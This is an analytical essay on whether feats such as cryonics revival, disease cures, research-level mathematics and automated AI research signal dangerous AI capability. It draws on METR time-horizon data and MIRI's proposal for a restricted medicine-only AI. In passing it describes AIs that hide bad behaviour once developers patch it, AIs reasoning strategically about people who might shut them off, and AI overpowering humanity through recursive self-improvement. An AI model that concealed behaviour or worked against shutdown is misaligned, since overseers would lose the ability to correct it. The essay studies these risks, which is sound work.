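Revival, like working nanotechnology, has no precedent, and the main proposals for it depend on much the same machinery. Ralph Merkle, who wrote *Revival of Alcor Patients*, also co-led the Nanofactory Collaboration. He describes three routes to revival, and the tools for each would have other uses.

| Route | What it needs | What else the tools could do |
|---|---|---|
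| Repair the body in place | Robots about 2 micrometres wide that tunnel through the blood vessels at cryogenic temperature | Similar robots could enter living people |
| Scan the body and rebuild it | A record of every atom, and a machine that can place atoms to match | Make other products, including weapons or computers |
| Scan the brain and emulate it | A detailed scan, and computers able to run the result | Run many copies of a mind at high speed |

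Merkle imagines doing the scan with rows of microscope tips 100 nanometres apart, which read the brain's surface and remove it a nanometre at a time. At his assumed speed, a brain 100 millimetres thick would take about 100 days, more than half of a six-month deadline. Covering a square 100 millimetres on each side would take a trillion tips, and the Collaboration's experimental team had trouble keeping even one in good condition.

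Merkle assumes that ordinary companies will already have built nanofactories and medical nanorobots, so cryonics organisations will only have to adapt them to the cold. An AI that started with today's tools would have to develop the nanofactories and nanorobots as well as adapt them. If it revived a patient by one of Merkle's routes, that would be strong evidence of dangerous competence, mostly because it would have developed the nanotechnology.

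A revived patient gives the AI very little power, unlike a factory that can copy itself. Revival by emulation is the most worrying route because an AI that could scan and run a human brain would have the main tool in Arbital's example of researchers working as software. It might also have to model human minds in detail, which Yudkowsky considered more dangerous than engineering nanosystems.

If researchers learn to vitrify a whole person reversibly, doctors could revive patients preserved that way just by warming them and treating their diseases. An AI that revived one of these patients would show far less ability than one that revived someone frozen in the 1970s, so the test would have to specify which patient the AI must revive.

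### Telling whether it worked

If an AI fails to revive a patient, the reason may be that the patient's memories no longer exist. If the doctors' 25.5% estimate is right, even an AI with perfect technique would fail about three times in four. Trying ten patients would raise the chance of at least one success to about 95%, but only if the patients' outcomes were independent. If the preservation method destroys memories, all ten attempts will fail. Much of the doctors' doubt is probably about the method, so extra patients might help very little.

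Success would be difficult to confirm too. Merkle expects software to reconstruct a damaged brain using deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. Such software can fill gaps with plausible guesses, and an AI could draw on the patient's letters and emails. The revived person might then talk convincingly about a childhood that the AI had partly invented. A patient could help others test for this by memorising a random password and leaving a sealed copy. If the revived person knew the password, at least one memory had probably survived, though that wouldn't show how many others had.

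The password also couldn't show whether the same person had returned, because an AI could run two emulations from one scan and both would know the password. Philosophers disagree about which methods of revival would count as survival, and some of the doctors raised similar doubts. One wrote that it is "very difficult to restore something we don't understand".

These doubts matter more to the patient than to someone judging the AI. An AI that turned a frozen body into a healthy adult who knew the password would have done something extraordinary, even if that adult was not the same person as the patient.

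Testers could avoid many of these problems by using animals. They could train a healthy mouse to find its way through a maze, vitrify it under anaesthesia, and ask the AI to return a living mouse that remembered the route. They could then compare it with untrained mice that went through the same procedure to see how much of its performance was memory. The mouse would have no disease to cure and would be preserved without a long delay. But this would also remove much of what makes revival difficult, and an AI might succeed through better cryoprotectants and faster warming, without building molecular machines.

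## Curing diseases: why medicine is a less clear marker

Doctors already cure some diseases, so "an AI cured a disease" could describe anything from routine drug design to something humanity has failed at for centuries. Nanotechnology and cryonics revival are clearer markers in this respect because nobody has done either.

### From hepatitis C to Alzheimer's disease

Hepatitis C is a viral infection of the liver. Researchers identified the virus in 1989, and American regulators approved sofosbuvir, a central drug in modern treatment, in 2013. The virus needs several of its own proteins to copy itself, and drugs can block these with little effect on the patient's cells. Unlike HIV, it doesn't insert its genes into the patient's DNA, so the infection dies out if the copying stops for long enough. A course of pills lasting 8 to 12 weeks cures more than 95% of patients.

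Sickle cell disease comes from one changed letter in the gene for part of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Scientists had found the resulting fault in the protein by the 1950s, but regulators did not approve a treatment using the gene-editing tool CRISPR until late 2023. For most of that time, researchers had no good way to edit DNA in living cells. In the treatment, doctors take out the patient's blood-forming stem cells and edit them to make the kind of haemoglobin that people have before birth. They then destroy the remaining stem cells with chemotherapy and put the edited ones back. In the main trial, 29 of 31 patients went at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

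Cancer has no comparable single cause. The AI news publication Transformer points out that cancer is more than 200 diseases, which affect different cells and parts of the body. The cells within one tumour also carry different mutations, so a drug can kill most of them and leave the resistant ones to grow back. Researchers can't easily watch this happen in a patient, because measuring what is inside a cell kills it. Even so, doctors already cure most testicular cancers and many other early tumours, so a marker task would have to specify which cancers the AI must cure.

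Researchers still disagree about what starts Alzheimer's disease. The approved antibody drugs modestly slowed patients' decline in trials of about 18 months. A cure could mean stopping the disease or restoring lost memories. Restoring memories might be impossible because the cells that died may have held the only record of them. Some cryonics patients may be beyond revival for the same reason.

| Disease | What people know about the cause | What a cure did, or would have to do | Time needed to see whether it worked |
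|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C | One virus with a few essential proteins | Stop the virus copying itself until none is left | 20 to 24 weeks, including 12 weeks after the last pill |
| Sickle cell disease | One changed letter in one gene | Edit the patient's blood-forming cells | At least a year |
| Cancer | Many mutations, which differ between patients and between cells | Remove or control every dangerous cell as the tumour evolves | Often years |
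| Alzheimer's disease | Several processes, in a disputed order | Stop the loss of brain cells, and perhaps restore what is gone | 18 months or more |

An AI might be able to cure another virus with a weak point as easy to target as hepatitis C's just by finding a molecule that fits a known protein. Once one gene-editing therapy works, an AI might treat a related blood disorder by changing which piece of DNA the editor cuts. Both treatments would be valuable, but developing them would take much less of the flexible search that is supposed to make hard tasks a sign of danger.

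### What narrow software can do

Medicine is a less clear marker than nanotechnology partly because people have already found cures for some diseases. In addition, narrow software can do parts of the search for new cures, trials in patients take time that intelligence can't remove, and a cure gives its maker little power over other people.

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a good example of how much narrow software can do. The disease progressively scars the lungs and makes breathing harder. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes separate programs for the two main parts of the design. One ranked possible targets in the body and picked out TNIK, a protein involved in scarring. The other generated molecules that might block it. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that the software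 looked for molecules that would form hydrogen bonds at a particular point on TNIK and fill a deep pocket beside it.

Insilico took about 18 months to get from the target to a drug candidate ready for the studies that precede human trials, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. The target seems to have been new, since Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that Zuojun Xu, who leads the drug's latest trial, said nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis. So specialised programs can make a novel contribution to medicine, and there is no reason to think these programs could escape human control. People also did much of the work, including the laboratory tests and the trials.

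Software does best where researchers have already collected a lot of clean data and can easily check the answer. AlphaFold had both advantages in predicting the shapes of proteins. As Transformer puts it, there is no "Cancer Data Bank". Much of the existing biomedical data is in old notebooks and on old disks, often without details that later researchers would need.

### What happened when patients took the drug

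After tests in 78 healthy volunteers, Insilico tried rentosertib on 71 adults with the disease in China. This phase 2a trial, an early test in patients, was meant mainly to check safety and tolerability. The investigators randomly assigned the patients to four roughly equal groups, which took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day, or a placebo for up to 12 weeks. Patients kept taking their usual medicines. Neither they nor their doctors knew who was getting the drug.

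Xu and his colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. They measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. Serious side effects were uncommon, but Drug Discovery and Development reports that liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

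The difference of about 119 millilitres is encouraging, because existing drugs only slow the disease. But with roughly 18 patients in each group, one person whose capacity rose by half a litre would raise the group's average by about 28 millilitres. The trial also tested three doses, which made it more likely that at least one would look good by chance. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the investigators called for longer trials in a larger and more varied group of patients.

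One such trial has started. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had given the drug to the first patient in a phase 3 trial, the large kind that usually comes before approval. It plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China for 52 weeks of treatment each. The main measure is the yearly decline in lung capacity. Even the first patient won't finish until September 2027, so nobody yet knows whether the improvement lasts.

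The treatment periods of these two trials add up to 64 weeks, but a six-month deadline allows only 26. Even if Insilico's software had designed the drug in an afternoon, the treatment periods would have been just as long.

### How much a better drug shortens the wait

Transformer reports that Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, makes a similar point. A trial that tests whether patients stay in remission for five years takes at least five years, and improving the odds that a drug works doesn't shorten the trial.

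A much larger effect can make it faster, though. When a trial compares deaths in two equal groups, statisticians can estimate the number of deaths they need to see with this formula:

D ≈ 31 / (ln h)²

Here h is the death rate with the drug divided by the death rate without it, and ln is the natural logarithm. D is the number of deaths that gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance.

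Suppose 1,000 patients start a trial on the same day, half of them get the drug, and 20% of untreated patients die each year. If the drug cuts the death rate by a quarter, the trial needs about 375 deaths, which takes nearly two and a half years. If the drug cuts the death rate by three quarters, the trial needs only 16 deaths, which takes about six weeks.

An AI that found extremely effective drugs could therefore show quite quickly that they kept people alive, but it couldn't show in six weeks that a cancer would not return in the third year or that the drug would not slowly damage the heart. Testers have to wait to confirm a cure for a disease that often comes back late. A hepatitis C cure can be confirmed unusually early, with a blood test 12 weeks after treatment, so one trial just fits into six months if every patient starts at once.

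Researchers might also replace a slow measurement with a fast one, such as the level of a blood chemical that predicts survival. AI could help find such chemicals, but to know that one predicts survival, researchers first have to measure it in patients and see how long they live.

### How much power a cure gives

A cure for hepatitis C doesn't help its owner overpower anyone. A company that owned the cure could make a lot of money, and a government might treat it favourably, but neither advantage compares with owning a cheap factory that can copy itself. Success with nanotechnology is worrying partly because of the product, whereas with a cure, almost all the evidence of danger has to come from what the AI learned or showed it could do while developing it.

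Some of those abilities are dangerous. Anthropic has warned that the biological design skills that speed up medicine could also help someone make a biological weapon, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that the company blocks protein design and other sensitive biology tasks on its model Claude Fable 5. An AI with hostile aims might use the same skills to attack people directly. How much the skills needed for a cure overlap with those needed for a weapon depends on the cure. Editing a patient's stem cells in a hospital has little in common with designing a germ that spreads, but the ability to predict how viruses evade the immune system is useful for both cures and weapons.

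### Anthropic's enzyme claim

Rentosertib came from specialised software, but general-purpose models have also started to contribute to biology. The best-known example so far has led to a dispute over how much of the work the AI did.

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* announced that agents running its model Claude had found a system resembling CRISPR, with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. The scientists had asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes, selected about 3,500, and narrowed those to the 20 most promising.

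One agent noticed a series of short repeated DNA sequences beside the genes for an unusual reverse transcriptase and an unknown protein. Anthropic named the system, which occurs in viruses that infect bacteria, ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. Anthropic says Claude was apparently the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein as parts of a larger system.

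Nobody knows what ART does. Anthropic says its first experiments, which human scientists carried out, suggest that ART might be programmable, like CRISPR. But the work has not been peer reviewed, and Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, as saying the results don't demonstrate gene editing.

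Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his unpublished doctoral research described "essentially the same finding". He told CNN that his team had been studying the system for years. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre had put drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems into his private account.

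He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, and says he couldn't prove it. He thinks information from his group might have reached the model in training, or the search might have involved more prior knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's description suggests. He finds the second explanation more plausible. Anthropic has said it did not train the model on users' transcripts, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that the company used his material.

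Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, also doubted that the AI had worked with so little help, pointing out that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists. He thinks AI is very good at searching large amounts of information for something rare, and less good at imaginative breakthroughs. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed, because the agents received a broad instruction and had to judge for themselves what was interesting.

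The scale of the search supports Finkelstein's description. The 950 agents worked for 21 hours, which adds up to about 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work for one person. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need weeks or months for this kind of analysis. The agents may have searched much more thoroughly than the expert would have, but individually they don't seem to have been faster.

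If Claude found the system independently, that is evidence that a general-purpose model can notice something new in biology without a person pointing to it. Nobody has used ART to treat anything, so we can't infer anything about cures from the finding.

### Amodei's forecasts and Javorsky's objections

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented the enzyme finding to the UN Security Council on the day it was announced. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that he called it "preliminary" but predicted "profound progress in the near future on diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia". In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expects many treatments that "work really well out of the blue" and wants regulators to be ready to take them seriously. He has conceded on social media that AI companies, including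 his own, haven't yet delivered on their big promises. Transformer found no drug on the market whose maker credited AI with discovering it.

Emilia Javorsky is a physician-scientist who directs a programme at the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI. In the institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, she argues that the complexity of biology, poor data and bad incentives hold back cancer cures more than a shortage of intelligence does. She expects AI to help with drug development, clinical trials and medical bureaucracy, but she objects to the promise that superintelligence will provide the cure.

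AI companies can use the promise of a cancer cure to argue against slowing down. Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026) explains that if superintelligence would cure cancer, anyone who delayed it would be letting people die. More than 188,000 people die of cancer every week. Amodei himself has called for slower AI development because of the risks, so he doesn't treat that argument as decisive.

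Both have an interest in the answer. Amodei sells AI, and Javorsky works for an organisation that wants companies to build it more cautiously. Their claims are also less opposed than they sound, since Amodei could be right that AI will find some very effective drugs, particularly for diseases with a known cause, while Javorsky is right that cancer will take much longer.

Where they do disagree, the evidence so far mostly supports Javorsky. Rentosertib's designers worked quickly, but its trials have taken much longer. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that his field can't practically scale up measurements of how long a primate lives. He also thinks laboratory robots have a long way to go, because biology experiments require many small decisions based on faint signals. Incentives can also stop a project, since even an excellent idea for a drug won't become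 a treatment if nobody will pay for the trial.

But this record is mostly about software that was no better than scientists at deciding which experiments to run. A much more capable AI might need far fewer experiments. In *F cancer*, Marcus accepts Javorsky's case for changing how people develop and test drugs, but thinks that beating cancer will also take AI that reasons better about chemistry, physics and biology. If he is right, limited intelligence is one of the obstacles to beating cancer.

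Javorsky's argument also makes curing cancer a worse marker. If progress depends on years of measurements, even a very dangerous AI would fail to cure cancer in six months. If researchers spent ten years collecting the right data and an AI then found the cure, the cure would be due in large part to the data.

### Could a medicine-only AI cure cancer?

Gillen and Barnett class curing cancer as a hard task, so they would expect an AI that could do it to be dangerous if it had the wrong aims. They say their paper, *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, represents their own views and not MIRI's. MIRI is more hopeful about what a narrow AI could do in its September 2025 *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*, which suggests that a carefully restricted AI might produce cures for cancer and many diseases of ageing before its developers saw any warning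 signs.

MIRI imagines a single international project, with every other frontier AI project banned and no pressure to hurry. A weak, passively safe AI would read medical papers and translate only the medical facts into a special-purpose language. The developers would then train a new AI on those facts. This new AI would learn nothing directly about human psychology, the wider world or how to reprogram itself.

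The translation is necessary because a paper on tumours also contains information about people. It mentions hospitals and funders, and its style and arguments reveal something about how its authors think. An AI that read enough papers could learn a good deal of psychology from them.

The developers would make the new AI more capable in cautious steps and end the project at the first warning sign. MIRI sets this threshold very low, and says Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, already showed such signs routinely. MIRI objects to what it sees as the usual practice of trying one patch after another until the bad behaviour disappears. Developers who don't understand the cause may only be selecting for AIs that hide the behaviour.

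MIRI treats each subject the AI learns as a safety burden, and some burdens as heavier than others. It guesses that these would make an AI dangerous sooner than medicine would:

- computer programming, computer science and AI research
- human psychology, and predicting what individual people will do
- game theory, for reasoning about conflicts
- decision theory, for reasoning about its own goals and their long-term consequences

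MIRI says the full list is long. Like Yudkowsky's 2021 ranking, this partial list puts AI research and psychology near the top. It adds subjects that an AI could use to think strategically about the people who might shut it off. Current general-purpose models learn all of these subjects because their training covers so much of the world.

Leaving these subjects out would only delay the problem. Some problems in medicine benefit from general intelligence, and MIRI thinks that an AI that keeps getting better at medicine will eventually get generally smarter. MIRI describes medical facts as "shadows cast by a larger world". A sufficiently capable AI could infer from them that the larger world exists, and could work out programming for itself, as humanity did. MIRI hopes the cures would come before that point.

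MIRI would rather nobody tried this. It calls the project "extremely dangerous" and doesn't expect it to work in practice, though it can't honestly call it impossible. It says it could count on one or two hands the people it would trust to run it. It raises the idea mainly to describe what an attempt would look like.

### Whether the two positions conflict

Much of the conflict disappears once it is clear which AI each side is discussing. Let c be the level of medical ability an AI needs to cure cancer, and let w be the level at which it shows its first warning sign. MIRI's hope for a medicine-only AI is:

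c < w

MIRI believes an ordinary model would become dangerous before it could cure cancer, since Claude 3 Opus had already shown warning signs when it was nowhere near finding a cure. Gillen and Barnett also write about models trained by current methods. They say a safely constrained powerful AI is possible, but unlikely to be built with those methods. So both sides could agree that a general-purpose model able to cure cancer would be dangerous, and that a very different kind of AI with the same ability might not be.

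They also give the AI different jobs. Gillen and Barnett imagine an AI that does the equivalent of years of human research and handles whatever obstacles come up. MIRI's AI could propose treatments while people ran the laboratories, recruited patients and dealt with regulators. The AI needs to know less about people when they do more of the project themselves.

Some disagreement remains over how much of cancer research is about biology. Gillen and Barnett give the example of a scientist who sorts through messy debates about which data are relevant and real, then decides which experiment to do next. Judging whether to believe a surprising result often means asking how carefully the team worked and what it had to gain. MIRI's translation step removes that information. The weak AI would have to decide which claims were facts before passing them on. If it chose badly, the stronger AI would learn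 from a database full of mistakes and couldn't trace their source.

Javorsky's point about data raises another problem for MIRI's proposal. If the existing papers don't contain enough information to cure cancer, the AI has to help choose new experiments, and Yudkowsky thought active science was probably more dangerous than analysing data others had collected. MIRI's hope is more plausible for a disease like sickle cell than for cancer as a whole, because the cause of sickle cell is known and the remaining work is mostly about molecules.

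Researchers could test part of this without trying to cure anything. They could train small models of different sizes on translated medical facts, then check how well each did on unseen medical problems and whether it had begun to work out anything about programming or people. If those other abilities appeared while the models were still poor at medicine, c would probably be above w even for a narrow AI, and Gillen and Barnett's view of cancer would apply more widely than MIRI hopes.

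## What tests and incidents show about the AI systems of 2025 and 2026

No one has yet built the medicine-only AI that MIRI imagined. The strongest models of 2026 learned mathematics, programming, biology and psychology together, and some gained dangerous skills around the time they began doing very difficult work. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra in its highest risk category for computer attacks. That month, the same model solved the last unsolved problem in one of the hardest mathematics tests.

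This fits the premise that the skills for hard tasks carry over to other aims, but the models may simply have been trained on both kinds of work. Companies improve their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This works best when a computer can check the result, as it quickly can for a proof, a program or a break-in. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration was mostly in programming and mathematics, which companies had explicitly targeted. It warned that progress may not have accelerated as much on work whose answers are harder to check.

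### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, grades tasks by how long they take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them and records how long they take. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the curve has this form:

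P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the AI's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. An AI is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average across tasks, and some tasks of that length are much harder for the AI than others. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a marker task were like the ones it always failed, running the AI again wouldn't help.

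In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the upper limit of an AI's ability, METR needs tasks that the AI fails, and it was running out of them. The problem was already severe for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for that model was 12 hours, but its confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66.

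The human times are also uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the new set had 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the others.

On 20 November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The new task set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), The Information reported that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

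### The distance to a marker task

METR's measurements make it possible to work out how much longer the horizon would have to become before it covered a marker task. The number of doublings needed is:

log₂(length of the task / current horizon)

A marker task that takes one person-year, or 2,000 hours, would be 125 times as long as 16 hours, so the horizon would have to double about seven times to reach it. A project of 100,000 person-years, roughly a quarter of the upper figure for the Manhattan Project, would require about 24 doublings.

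| Size of the task | Compared with 16 hours | Doublings | Time at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person-year | 125 times | about 7 | about 28 months |
| 100,000 person-years | 12.5 million times | about 24 | about 8 years |

The four-month doubling time is a round figure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's January figures are 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. Faisal puts the latest figure at 3.6 months. If we use that figure and start from a 40-hour week, the two waits are about 20 months and a little under seven years.

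None of these numbers is a forecast of when an AI will complete a marker task, partly because the starting point is very uncertain. The top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 13 times the bottom, a gap of nearly four doublings, or about 15 months of progress.

A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AIs. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody has such data for tasks that take a person-year.

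Another problem with the figure of 100,000 person-years is that it measures total labour, which METR's horizon does not. METR says that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a thousand-hour task, since different people could do them at the same time. Much of a large project can be split up this way. Apollo took about eight years to reach the Moon, which is 16,000 working hours for one person, or ten doublings from 16 hours. Measured by total labour, Apollo is up to 29 doublings away. The right number of doublings for a marker task probably lies between the two kinds of estimate and depends on how well an AI can divide up the work.

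Even after enough doublings for its 50% horizon to match a project's length, the AI would fail half the time. A chart in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about 4 hours. If its 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours, the curve's slope parameter b is 1, and the chance of completing a 2,000-hour task is 1 in 126. That calculation extends the curve far beyond any task METR has tried, so it only illustrates how much reliability matters on long projects.

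METR's tasks are also mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covered other work, including driving and using a computer, and found similar exponential trends but widely different horizons. None of METR's software tasks involves growing a crystal or keeping a microscope tip in good condition, and those steps may take up most of the time in a nanotechnology project.

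Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the measurements are almost no evidence of whether AI will transform the world. He points out that METR's tasks never involve working or competing with other agents, and that few of them punish mistakes. Negotiating with a steel producer, one of Gillen and Barnett's obstacles, involves both. But he overstates his case, because a model with a time horizon of a week can clearly do things that a model with a horizon of four minutes can't, even if nobody can say how much closer it is to building a working nanofactory.

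### Mathematics

Mathematics is where AI has come closest to doing what humanity finds very difficult. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of problems with answers that a computer can check, and its hardest level, Tier 4, has research-level problems. When Epoch launched that level in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and it later solved the only one that no AI had managed, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The scores aren't strictly comparable because Epoch had changed the problems, but correcting a few dozen problems can't account for most of the increase.

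Unlike those problems, whose answers somebody already knew, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis were unsolved. On 6 October OpenAI also released 722 manuscripts from the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes work, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People still have to check that the Lean statement matches the manuscript's claim, but this is much easier than checking a long proof by hand. OpenAI says that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so it is too early to count all 722 as discoveries.

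These results settle less of the dispute between Ngo and Yudkowsky about theorem provers than they seem to. They show that an AI can do mathematics at this level without humanity losing control of the world soon afterwards. Yudkowsky had already allowed for that in 2021, but he doubted that an AI could understand mathematics more deeply than people do and still understand little else.

GPT-6 Astra can't resolve that question, because its makers trained it on far more than mathematics. It can also write software and attack computers, but it learned from a great deal of code and didn't have to work these skills out from number theory. General models reached this level of ability before any system that knew only mathematics. This is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because AI companies put most of their money into general models for commercial reasons, and a specialised prover with the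 same budget might have done as well.

Being superhuman at proofs also hasn't made the models dependable at simpler work. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test in which the model has to find the relevant figures in real spreadsheets and reports. By OpenAI's own count, the model got 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts and the rest wrong at least once.

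### AI research

Yudkowsky ranked writing AI code as more dangerous than engineering nanosystems, and AI companies are now working hard to automate it. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks investigating inside Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at roughly twice the earlier rate, and that its own use of AI probably explained most of the increase.

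The main public evidence is an index of Anthropic's benchmark scores. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's estimate that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that does the same. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

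Outsiders can't easily judge between these explanations, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping its competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on hidden evidence, so the report is more useful than a company's own announcement, though it provides much less than an independent audit would. METR (2026) had worked under another restriction in September, when Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5 before METR approved the final text.

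OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish real research tasks without human help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate.

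These figures are much lower than METR's chart would suggest. A rough calculation that treats OpenAI's two groups as 3-hour and 6-hour tasks and fits the same curve to the October figures gives b = 0.66, a 50% horizon of about 2.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes. Naam estimates the 80% horizon at OpenAI to be 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous and impossible tasks, and Google's to be about nine minutes. On METR's tests, the best models have a 50% horizon of about a week.

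Naam concludes that charts like METR's greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. He makes a good case that real work is harder, but progress on it has still been fast. Success on the longer tasks at OpenAI nearly tripled in seven months. The 80% horizon looks worse than the 50% horizon partly because agents fail some short tasks for reasons largely unrelated to length, such as not knowing what the researcher wanted.

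Agents have the most trouble deciding what is worth doing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The team reran one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the outcome was similar. Two questions are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their question.

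METR's November tests support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and had its own staff score them. The staff found none of the designs useful, though METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

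Agents can make small discoveries when the goal is clear. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR gave each model up to $10,000 to spend on improving a program that volunteers had already optimised heavily. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. METR very roughly estimated that people spent about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% improvement, including much time on ideas that failed.

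So current systems can do a lot of the labour in AI research but much less of the open-ended search that Gillen and Barnett associate with danger, though that may be changing. According to Infobae, OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas in the first phase of training GPT-6 Astra. Some of them said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, in conversation with the company's coding agent, Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said he had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

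Some researchers think that the danger will come from this feedback loop, and that nanotechnology will come later, if at all. Ajeya Cotra of METR told Mother Jones readers that systems emerging from such a loop could "very quickly develop novel weapons" and easily overpower humanity. The magazine also reports that many premises of such arguments are hotly contested, and that most people in this community think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

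### Novices in a biology laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI helps people with physical experiments comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use AI models. Everyone attempted a set of laboratory tasks of the kind used in virus research.

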